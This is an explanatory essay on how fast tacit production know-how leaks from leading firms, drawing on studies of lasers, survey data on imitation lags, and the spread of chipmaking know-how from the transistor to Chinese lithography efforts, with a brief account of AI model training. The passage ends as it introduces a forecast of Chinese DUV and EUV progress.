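# How Fast Tacit Know-How Leaks from Frontier Firms: Evidence from Chips, Jet Engines, Nuclear Weapons and Medicines, and What It Implies for AI

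## What is tacit production knowledge, and what counts as a leak?

Tacit production knowledge is the knowledge people use to make something but have not put into words, and often cannot. Factories also have codified knowledge, such as drawings, recipes and manuals that a competent stranger could follow. Production know-how includes both kinds, and covers whatever a firm needs to make a product reliably, at scale and at a tolerable cost. A firm or state that wants this know-how (the follower) may catch up with one that has it (the leader) within months, or may still be trying decades later. Tacit knowledge is a common explanation for the long delays.

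The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began from the remark that there are things we know but cannot tell. Cyclists can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on the small muscular acts that make it up, and that turning full attention onto those acts wrecks the performance. Recognition works in much the same way. Medical students read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to spot it at the bedside, under a teacher. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the parts of a skill and so help with training. But pupils still have to discover for themselves what the teacher could not tell them.

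How much know-how is tacit in this strong sense is disputed. Polanyi thought that all knowledge rests on something tacit, so no document is ever complete in itself. Management writers later simplified this into a division between tacit and explicit knowledge, as Kimble recounts in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. Economists were suspicious of the term. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complained, on Kimble's account, that people mistake unwritten knowledge for knowledge that cannot be written down. A research group may know its manual so well that nobody opens it any more, and a visitor concludes that there is no manual. Another group may never have written one because nobody disagreed about how to do the work. In such cases, whether to write the knowledge down depends on whether the benefit justifies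 the effort.

Any estimate of delay has to account for whether know-how is merely unwritten or nobody can articulate it. The first kind can leave a firm in a document as soon as somebody writes it down, while the second has to travel some other way. An outsider often cannot tell which kind a firm has.

### Copying a laser

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), a sociological study of physicists, traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. This was a new carbon dioxide laser that ran at ordinary air pressure, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere. It is hard to pass an even electrical discharge through gas that dense because the current tends to jump across in an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had a TEA laser working early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing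 it early in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two run by the government (one of them for defence) and five in university departments, that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Several had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had. Four of the twelve main transfers that Collins charted involved someone moving for a long period. A go-between also needed to have built a laser to pass on the skill.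 Two respondents described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

Part of the reason was concealment. A member of Origin told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked because the visitors did not know what to ask.

The source laboratories did not understand their own device. Collins later gave a simple example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change in current) was too high and the laser did not work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.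 The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show how long a wire should be, and the length mattered in this laser.

A source laboratory could also overstate the precision needed. One passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one of the laboratories found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that co-operation on this point alone would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

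It is a small study, and Collins admitted that the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because nobody in a new field has learned the tacit part as a student. Concealment and tacitness are also hard to separate in this case. Collins did not claim that copying from written accounts, or reinventing the device without them, was impossible. The British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version no more than six months after Origin. But the study does establish that a growing literature was a very poor guide to who could build the device.

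### Why a firm may not know which of its habits matter

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later studied a harder case: measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating, which physicists express as a quality factor, or Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 400 million. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. Then, after exchanges of visits that began in 1998, the Glasgow group measured more than 100 million.

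The Glasgow physicists had learned to hang the crystal from a very short, fine silk thread instead of the steel piano wire they had been using, and to keep making tiny adjustments for days after they would once have accepted a low reading. They had also learned that the thread needed a film of grease, and that too much or too little spoiled the result. The Russian visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group found by trial and error that only some people had the right kind of skin for this.

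Some of this was already in print. The Russians' own book recommended a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", where the thread touched the crystal, and it contained a drawing of a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, and there is no vocabulary for specifying the right amount of fat. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim, because Western physicists also had reasons to doubt the result and had little contact with Russian laboratories. An Australian group reported an independent replication at about the same time, using tungsten wire.

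One kind of knowledge that passes on such visits, which Collins called unrecognised knowledge, bears directly on factories. The host does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, the visitor picks up the habit, and neither notices. A firm cannot guard, sell or teach such knowledge very well. Economists use the term causal ambiguity when nobody fully knows which causes produce a good result. Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, modelled an industry in which firms cannot know before entering how efficient they will be. In the model, that uncertainty is enough to produce lasting differences in profit between firms, even without market power or economies of scale. This theoretical result shows that ambiguity could protect a leader, but it does not show how often it does so.

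In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Craig Barrett, former chairman of the chipmaker Intel, recalled half a dozen Intel plants that nominally ran the same technology, each with its own equipment and recipes. Moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". Intel had this trouble even though it owned all the plants and had no reason to keep secrets between them. Barrett's remedy was to make every plant the same, down to the paint and the tiles, and a firm that copies everything in this way doesn't need to know which details matter.

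### Four things that can leak

A leak, in the broad sense, happens whenever useful knowledge passes from a leader to a follower, whether by theft, hiring, publication or sale. It helps to distinguish between the fact that something is possible, the design, the production process, and the tools and materials that embody knowledge.

The knowledge that something can be done is the easiest kind to pass on and the hardest to keep secret once a product is on sale. Origin's researchers had built their laser despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work. Most British physicists learned that it did work from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. After that, anyone whose laser failed knew that they had done something wrong and that it was worth carrying on. The helium–neon laser takes great patience to line up, and one physicist told Collins that without knowing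 it could work, "you would never believe it".

A product's design is its parts, their dimensions and how they fit together. Rivals can learn much of it from articles and patents, or by taking a sample apart. The production process is how to turn raw materials into a working product repeatedly, including the order of the steps, the settings, and what to do when a batch fails. Much of the tacit knowledge is about this process, and it isn't visible in the finished product.

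Tools and materials are different because a buyer can benefit from the knowledge without acquiring it. One British laboratory whose own attempt at a TEA laser had failed bought a finished one from Canada. Collins counts such "turnkey" packaging among the ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. But a follower who has bought a machine may be unable to build or improve one, and depends on the seller to keep selling.

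### What the follower brings

The speed of a leak also depends on the follower. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. The paper argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research therefore both produces new findings and keeps the firm able to understand other people's. Among the physicists, too, the number of visits a laboratory needed before its laser worked depended partly on the expertise it already had.

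Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm can quickly acquire know-how by hiring someone who has it. The recruit's knowledge has to be combined with the firm's own routines and needs, which are largely tacit and which people learn only by working there. The recruit's colleagues must also know enough to understand what the recruit tells them. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which new developments are important, and getting back in becomes steadily more expensive.

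Cohen and Levinthal's statistical evidence, from 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the mid-1970s, is suggestive but rather indirect. Useful outside knowledge was more strongly associated with higher research spending when it came from basic science, which firms should find harder to apply, than when it came from applied science. This is what one would expect if firms do research partly to learn from others. But they did not directly measure how hard the learning was, and they observed research spending, not the speed of copying.

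### Three measures of delay

The time it takes to copy a technology can be measured in several ways. The first-copy lag is the time from the leader's first working product to the follower's first working version. The competitive-production lag is the time from the leader's volume production to the follower's production at comparable quality, reliability and yield (the share of output that works). The frontier gap is how far behind the follower is at a given date, measured in years of the leader's progress.

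An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a firm makes its first working ceramic valve in 2000 and reaches volume production by 2003. A rival cuts open an early sample and makes a working copy in 2002, so the first-copy lag is two years. But nine in ten of the rival's valves crack in the kiln, and the rest wear out early. The rival fixes these faults one at a time and finally matches the leader's 2003 quality, dependability and reject rate in 2023, so the competitive-production lag is twenty years. The leader kept improving its valve until 2010 and then stopped. The frontier gap in 2023 is therefore seven years, because the rival lacks the improvements the leader made between 2003 and 2010. If the leader had kept improving the valve through 2023, the gap would be twenty years.

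The measured lag also depends on the starting date. The TEA laser worked in early 1968, so counting from its announcement in 1970 leaves out two years in which it was successfully kept secret. A lag may also be long because the follower started late or did not try very hard, so it does not prove that the technology was difficult to copy.

### What training an AI model involves

Training an AI model is also a production process, and its product is a file. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers start with roughly random weights and use a program to adjust them in tiny steps over an enormous number of examples. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. In the first large stage, pre-training, the adjustments make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast collection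 of documents. In the later stage, post-training, developers refine the model using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the adjustments favour whatever scored well. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the finished model. Some developers let everyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. A follower who has only the weights is in much the same position as the laboratory that bought its laser from Canada. It can use and even modify a working product, but it does not yet have frontier training capability, the ability to train from the start a model about as capable as the best that exist. For that it also needs the data, the computing hardware, and people who know how to choose the methods and what to do when a long training run starts to go wrong.

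## How quickly do rivals learn what a firm knows in ordinary industry?

In most manufacturing industries, rivals find out what a firm is doing within a year or two. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. The first period presumably starts when the firm makes its decision and the second once the new product or process exists, which would explain why the decision seems to take longer to leak than the details.

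A year is therefore a reasonable base rate for how long information takes to reach rivals. But a rival can know how a product works and still be unable to make it, as happened to the laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser from written sources.

### From information to a working copy

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a 1981 study of imitation costs that he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. They gathered figures on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. For each product, they compared the innovator's spending and time with the cost and time of imitating it legally, counting everything from applied research to the factory and the marketing launch. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

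Products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator's costs were either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. For about half, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator.

The 70% figure measures how long the imitator works, starting from its own first research, so the delay that customers see also depends on when the imitator begins. Suppose an innovator spends five years bringing a new pump to market. At the average ratio, a rival needs three and a half years. If the rival starts on the day the pump goes on sale, it will launch three and a half years after the innovator. If it hears of the project after eighteen months and starts at once, it could in principle launch on the same day as the innovator, but it would probably take longer than the average because there would be no finished pump to copy.

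For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the imitators' products were no better. In a substantial share of these cases the innovator had a technological edge, often know-how from long and specialised experience with related products and processes. Mansfield noted that patents do not disclose this know-how and that rivals have trouble obtaining it, "at least for a period of time", but he did not say how long.

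Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) reported a larger survey, usually known as the Yale survey, in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*. They asked how long a competent rival would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market, and 650 senior research managers in 130 industries answered. Duplicating an innovation this well is harder than making a first working copy but easier than matching the leader's quality and yield. The table shows the number of industries by their median respondent's answer.

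| Type of innovation | Within 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years, or no timely copy possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical unpatented product | 85 | 39 | 4 | 1 |
| Typical unpatented process | 74 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| Major unpatented product | 25 | 89 | 12 | 3 |
| Major unpatented process | 22 | 84 | 17 | 6 |
| Major patented product | 8 | 64 | 40 | 17 |
| Major patented process | 4 | 72 | 37 | 16 |

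Managers usually estimated that rivals would need one to three years to copy a major innovation, and a year or less to copy a routine unpatented one. Their estimates were slightly longer for processes than for products, except among major patented innovations, but the difference is smaller than one might expect if process knowledge were mostly tacit. In a handful of industries, shown in the last column, managers thought that even without a patent, a major innovation would stay out of reach for more than five years or that no rival could copy it in time to matter.

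Levin and colleagues also found that duplication was very expensive in several industries where patents gave little protection, including guided missiles, food machinery, electric welding equipment, and industrial gears and drives. They suggested that the complexity of such products makes reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) inherently costly.

Information about an innovation may spread through an industry within a year, but few firms have the absorptive capacity to use it. In most industries, the median respondent thought that only three to five firms could copy a major innovation, and that six to ten could copy a typical one.

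Competitors have also been entering new markets sooner. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long after the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations later competitors began entering. The average fell from almost 33 years around the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Such a large fall is hard to dismiss, even with only 46 products. But I would not attribute all of it to faster leakage. A firm that knows how to make a product may still stay out because the market is too small or a patent has years to run.

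Some of the cost of copying would remain even if nobody kept secrets. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what it costs a multinational to transfer a manufacturing technology from its plants in one country to plants in another, counting all the resources needed to make the transfer succeed. If the drawings and manuals contained everything, this cost would be little more than that of sending them and explaining a few points. Intel's trouble moving products between its own plants suggests it can be much higher. An imitator faces a similar cost without the owner's help.

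Firms started sharing technology with their own subsidiaries earlier. Mansfield cited a study of American multinationals in which about 27% of the technologies transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978. The increase partly reflects when firms chose to share, so it doesn't show that transfers became easier.

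### How the information gets out

The managers in the Yale survey also rated seven ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). On average they rated independent research highest, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Such research can still draw on a rival's success, because a firm that knows its rival has succeeded can aim its own work at the same result. One manager told Levin and colleagues that this work often helped with the firm's other projects too.

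Licensing came next for processes, at 4.6. Publications and technical meetings, hiring the rival's research staff, and reverse engineering all scored between 4.0 and 4.1. Patent documents and conversations with the rival's employees scored a little lower. The ratings for products were nearly the same, except that reverse engineering rose to 4.8.

The averages hide differences between industries. In 43 of the 130 industries, personal contact was the best way to learn about a new process, and hiring the rival's researchers scored 5.1. In another 19, hiring scored only 2.4, and only independent research and reverse engineering scored 4 or more. Levin and colleagues warned that these groupings fitted the data rather loosely, but the groupings still give reason to doubt that any one channel dominates everywhere.

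### Head starts, secrecy and patents

If most information leaks so soon, firms would seem to have little reason to innovate. The Yale managers used the same seven-point scale to rate six ways of protecting the advantage from a new process or product. Five are relevant here (the sixth was using patents to earn royalties).

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
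| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Managers thought lead time and the learning curve protected their firms better than patents did. Lead time is the head start an innovator gets from being first. The learning curve, which was especially important in chipmaking, is the fall in a firm's costs as its cumulative output grows. Managers rated secrecy above patents for protecting processes but below them for protecting products, presumably because a firm can hide its factory but has to sell its product. Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most respondents rated product patents above every other means of protection.

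The time and cost of duplication had almost no correlation with how highly managers rated lead time and learning, so a high rating for lead time doesn't mean that copying is slow. Levin and colleagues thought this reasonable, because a head start can be profitable even when duplication is quick and cheap. A firm two years ahead can earn good profits in that time, and may have moved on to the next product by the time rivals catch up.

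Patents also delay rivals less than their legal force would suggest. In the 1981 study, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch. The firms believed that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For two of the unpatented products, the firms thought a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster by forcing the innovator to disclose its secrets.

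There is some evidence that secrecy works. In 1994 the Carnegie Mellon survey collected 1,489 questionnaires from the heads of research units at American manufacturers. It asked them what percentage of their innovations each method, such as secrecy, had effectively protected. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity* (Cohen and Walsh, 2000) used the survey to measure how much research information passed between rivals, based on the share of respondents in each industry who said that information from rivals had suggested new research projects. Other things being equal, less information flowed in industries where secrecy was more effective.

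Cohen and Walsh also found that industries with more of this information flow spent more on research relative to sales. What firms learned from rivals therefore seems to have added to their own research more than it replaced it, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity. But Cohen and Walsh described their model of what drives the information flows as exploratory, and the model compares 54 industries at a single time. It shows that secrecy reduces leakage, but it doesn't measure how many months of delay secrecy adds.

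### How far to trust the one-year figure

Almost all of these numbers are managers' estimates. The points on the Yale scale have no fixed meaning, so one manager's 5 may be another's 4, and managers within the same industry often disagreed. The samples are also old and American. The Yale survey left out firms without publicly traded shares, so it missed most start-ups.

The selection of cases probably makes copying look easier than it is. Mansfield and colleagues studied products that had reached the market. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the 48, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take. An imitator that spent years on a product and gave up would not appear in these figures. I think this is a serious gap for studying long leads, because I would expect imitators to fail most often where the know-how is hardest to acquire.

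Managers also cannot report the spread of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, so the one-year figure leaves it out.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* offers a check that doesn't depend on managers' memories, because it measured how long it took for later work to cite earlier work. Between firms, the most common lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are much longer than a year, but they don't contradict Mansfield because they include the time needed to do new work and publish it. They do suggest that information takes several years to show up in what rivals produce. Citations also track only knowledge that somebody wrote down.

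### The puzzle of long leads

Some delays are far longer than any of these figures, partly because a country can know about a technology without using it. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes a way to measure how many years a country is behind the United States in using a technology. In 1990 Uruguay produced about as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Secrecy does not explain this gap. Poverty, weak demand and a shortage of capital can all keep a country behind in a technology that it could buy.

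But other long leads have lasted even though skilled rivals were trying to catch up, as the Moscow group's lead in measuring sapphire did. Rivals generally learn how a new product works within a year, so they should not need decades to match it. When they do, either the information that leaked lacked something essential or the obstacle was something other than information.

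## How did chipmaking know-how spread, and where did it stay put?

Chipmaking know-how has spread at very different speeds. A chip is a circuit of tiny electronic switches, called transistors, that a factory builds in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. In the 1950s and 1960s, firms based in Britain typically brought a new American device to market about two years after its launch. China, by contrast, has been trying since 2002 to build its own advanced machines for printing circuits onto wafers. It took until 2026 for a Chinese firm to start producing a type of machine that the Dutch firm ASML had introduced in 2004.

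### How the transistor got out

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Langlois and Steinmueller's *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* describes how AT&T patented the device, then disclosed how to make it, licensed the patents widely and encouraged interested firms to visit. At a symposium in April 1952, Bell Labs engineers taught the production methods to firms that had each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and showed them around a working transistor factory. The inventor's own engineers thus gave these firms the personal contact that Collins's laser builders had needed.

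Jack Morton, an AT&T vice-president, said the firm shared its know-how because the transistor was too big for one company to develop alone, and because bread cast on the water "sometimes comes back angel food cake". AT&T's main business was telephones, so it stood to gain from better components no matter who improved them. It was also defending an antitrust suit that the US government had brought in 1949. A firm whose main business was selling transistors would have had less reason to share.

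Know-how also spread when employees left. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, moved to California and founded his own laboratory. It never succeeded commercially, and in 1957 eight of his staff left to start the semiconductor division of Fairchild Camera and Instrument. Two years later Fairchild developed the planar process, which made it possible to produce transistors in batches in the flat surface of a piece of silicon and led to the integrated circuit. Fairchild later lost people too, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who founded Intel in 1968. California does not enforce most non-competes, so they were free to leave.

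Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how quickly about 20 of these innovations reached Britain between 1950 and 1975. On average, the first firm began selling a new device there 1.4 years after the device first went on sale anywhere. Half of the firms that would eventually sell it had entered the market by 3.2 years. The planar transistor arrived after 1.25 years, and 37 firms went on to sell it. The slowest device took 6.6 years.

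Many of those firms were American companies that exported to Britain or manufactured there, so these averages are weak evidence of when British engineers could make the device. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), an earlier study of how semiconductors spread between countries, also measured lags without separating locally owned producers from foreign ones. Lake separated the two for 12 major innovations. The first three British-based firms entered, on average, about two years after the American launch, and this lag hardly changed over the whole period.

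Two years is close to what the managers in the Yale survey expected for a major innovation in an ordinary industry. But British firms had plenty of help. Several held Bell licences from 1952, and others bought rights to American processes. The larger ones also spent heavily on their own research. Even so, Lake found that British firms' range of competing products kept shrinking relative to the Americans'.

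### Why a working chip is only the start

A chipmaker needs a high yield as well as a working design, because it pays to process the whole wafer whether or not the chips on it work. Suppose fatal defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per unit of area, and each chip has area A. The average chip then has D × A defects. The probability that a chip has none, which is the yield Y, is

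Y = e^(−DA)

If there is an average of one fatal defect per square centimetre and each chip covers one square centimetre, the yield is 37%, because some chips have two or three defects and others have none. If engineers reduce the defects to one for every five square centimetres, the yield rises to 82% and the cost of each good chip falls by more than half. Actual yields may be somewhat higher than this calculation predicts, partly because defects tend to cluster and so spoil fewer chips.

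Industry yields rose from below 1% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, 40% in 1970 and more than 80% in 1975, according to figures that Lake collected. By the formula, going from 1% to 80% means cutting the average number of fatal defects per chip from 4.6 to about 0.2. Defects have many independent causes whose effects multiply, so ten causes that would each ruin 5% of chips leave a yield of only 60%. Taking a finished chip apart does not reveal which causes of failure its maker removed.

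Firms find most of these causes by producing chips. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured the resulting learning curve in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using quarterly data on seven generations of memory chip from 1974 to 1992. Each doubling of cumulative output cut a firm's costs by about 20% on average. Firms learned about a third as much from each additional chip a rival made as from each additional chip of their own, whether or not the rival was in the same country.

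Even when a rival's chip teaches a firm only a third as much as one of its own, learning from rivals matters, because the rest of the industry usually makes far more chips than any one firm. Suppose an industry has made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 50 million and a smaller firm 10 million. Counting each rival chip as a third of a chip, the leader has experience equivalent to about 67 million chips and the smaller firm 40 million. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience, the leader's costs would be about 15% lower than the smaller firm's. They would be about 40% lower if firms learned only from their own output.

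Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped little with the next, which would have let followers start each generation on more equal terms. However, they inferred costs from prices and market shares, and they studied only firms that already made memory chips. Their results therefore show that know-how spreads well among capable producers, but not how hard it is to become one.

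### Copying everything

Engineers who bring a process to a new plant normally want to improve it, perhaps with a newer machine or a more convenient layout. Intel's policy of making every plant the same, called Copy Exactly, requires them to reproduce the original first and to make any later change at every plant.

The sacrifice makes sense because a chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a small change in one can ruin the result of another much later. Testing every difference between two plants would cost more than eliminating them all. Copy Exactly is good evidence of causal ambiguity inside a leading firm, although Intel also had other reasons for it. Engineers can reuse one plant's solutions at an identical plant, and customers don't need to worry about which plant made their chips.

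A rival has no access to the original plant, so it cannot use the same method, but it can hire someone who has worked there.

### One engineer, three companies

Liang Mong-song was a senior research manager at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the business of making chips for other firms. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued. In 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in August 2015. By then Samsung had been mass-producing 14-nanometre chips for about half a year, and had started a few months before TSMC began volume production of its comparable 16-nanometre chips. (These numbers are names for generations of technology. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer measures any particular part of the chip.)

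In October 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, nearly five years after Samsung. Its 7-nanometre chips appeared in a commercial product in 2022, four years after TSMC began making that generation. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, say that Liang and the engineers he brought with him turned SMIC into a global player. They also say he raised its yield on 14-nanometre chips from 3% to 95% in less than a year.

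The timing at both companies is consistent with the view that an experienced engineer can save a follower years. Someone who has already achieved a good yield on a similar process knows which problems to expect and which fixes would waste time. But it is hard to say how many years Liang saved. Samsung already had huge memory-chip plants, plenty of money and its own research programme. SMIC's yield would have improved somewhat with practice under anyone, and Liang brought a team, so the improvement was not Liang's work alone.

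His knowledge was limited to running chipmaking machines, and SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips on machines from ASML. When export controls cut SMIC off from ASML's best machines, it could not replace them by hiring people who knew how to use them.

### Machines that are harder to copy than chips

The most difficult of these machines perform lithography, shining light through a patterned mask to print a circuit onto a wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines also put very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Chipmakers can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells them.

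An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but its EUV machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese firms with long experience of lithography, never made EUV a commercial success. Their failure suggests that the difficulty goes well beyond secrecy or export controls.

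Other chipmaking equipment has proved easier to master. Industry figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* show that Chinese suppliers held more than 40% of the domestic market in 2025 for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films on them. Their share in lithography was 18%, mostly for packaging or older types of chip.

Weak demand held back Chinese lithography as well. SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. It found buyers for its machines for packaging finished chips, but chipmakers showed little interest in its machines for printing circuits because they could buy better ones from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory. SMEE therefore had little chance to learn by doing, which explains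 some of the long delay. Export controls have since given Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to accept inferior machines.

### A prototype that makes light

China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked the sale. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret government project in Shenzhen to build one. Its anonymous sources said a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip.

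The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, and some worked under false names. The sources thought that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the recruits' intimate knowledge of the technology. The project also took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras recorded their work, and earned a bonus when they succeeded.

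All this produced a crude machine that filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's is about the size of a school bus. The machine mainly lacked optics as good as those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML. The former ASML employees could explain how the mirrors had to perform, but they lacked Zeiss's ability to make them. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

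China's first-copy lag in EUV is about 24 years, counting from ASML's first prototype in 2001. But China made EUV a national goal only in 2015, and Low and colleagues date its serious effort from about 2021, which would mean that its prototype took only about four years. That prototype is not a fully independent copy, because it was assembled partly from ASML's own components, and China has not yet reached competitive production.

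Progress since then has been modest. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. A research group in Harbin had already reached about 100 watts with a different kind of source, while ASML's production machines use about 600. A dimmer source has to expose each wafer for longer, so the machine prints fewer wafers an hour.

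Prototypes are also a good way to attract attention and funding. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled a Chinese announcement of a DUV machine that had caused a stir a few years earlier. Ahn had not yet heard of anyone using that machine in mass production. Experts Jo consulted doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

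### Five machines in 2026

DUV has moved faster. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and a newer firm called Yuliangsheng, began producing immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. In *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sterling compared this with the 131 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2025. Five machines are about 4% of ASML's total, and 20 would be about 15%.

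The first five machines had reached customers by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Validation means chipmakers try the machines on their production lines before relying on them. The machines can reportedly print the patterns for 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure, and those for 7-nanometre chips in several. But nobody has published how many wafers an hour they handle, or how accurately they align each layer with the one beneath. ASML's best immersion machines handle 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nanometres.

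Aishengna's machines also depend on important components from Japan. Tom's Hardware reported that late deliveries limited production in 2026. New export controls could stop the deliveries altogether. A Chinese company can assemble an immersion machine, but Chinese industry does not yet have all the know-how needed to make its components.

### A forecast from ASML's own history

A month before Aishengna's machines became public, Low and colleagues published their forecast with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They wanted to know when China would overcome the shortage of lithography machines that limits its production of AI chips, so they ignored prototypes and chose two demanding milestones. The first is large-scale commercial use of Chinese-made DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production. The second is large-scale commercial use of Chinese-made EUV machines capable of producing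 5-nanometre or more advanced chips.

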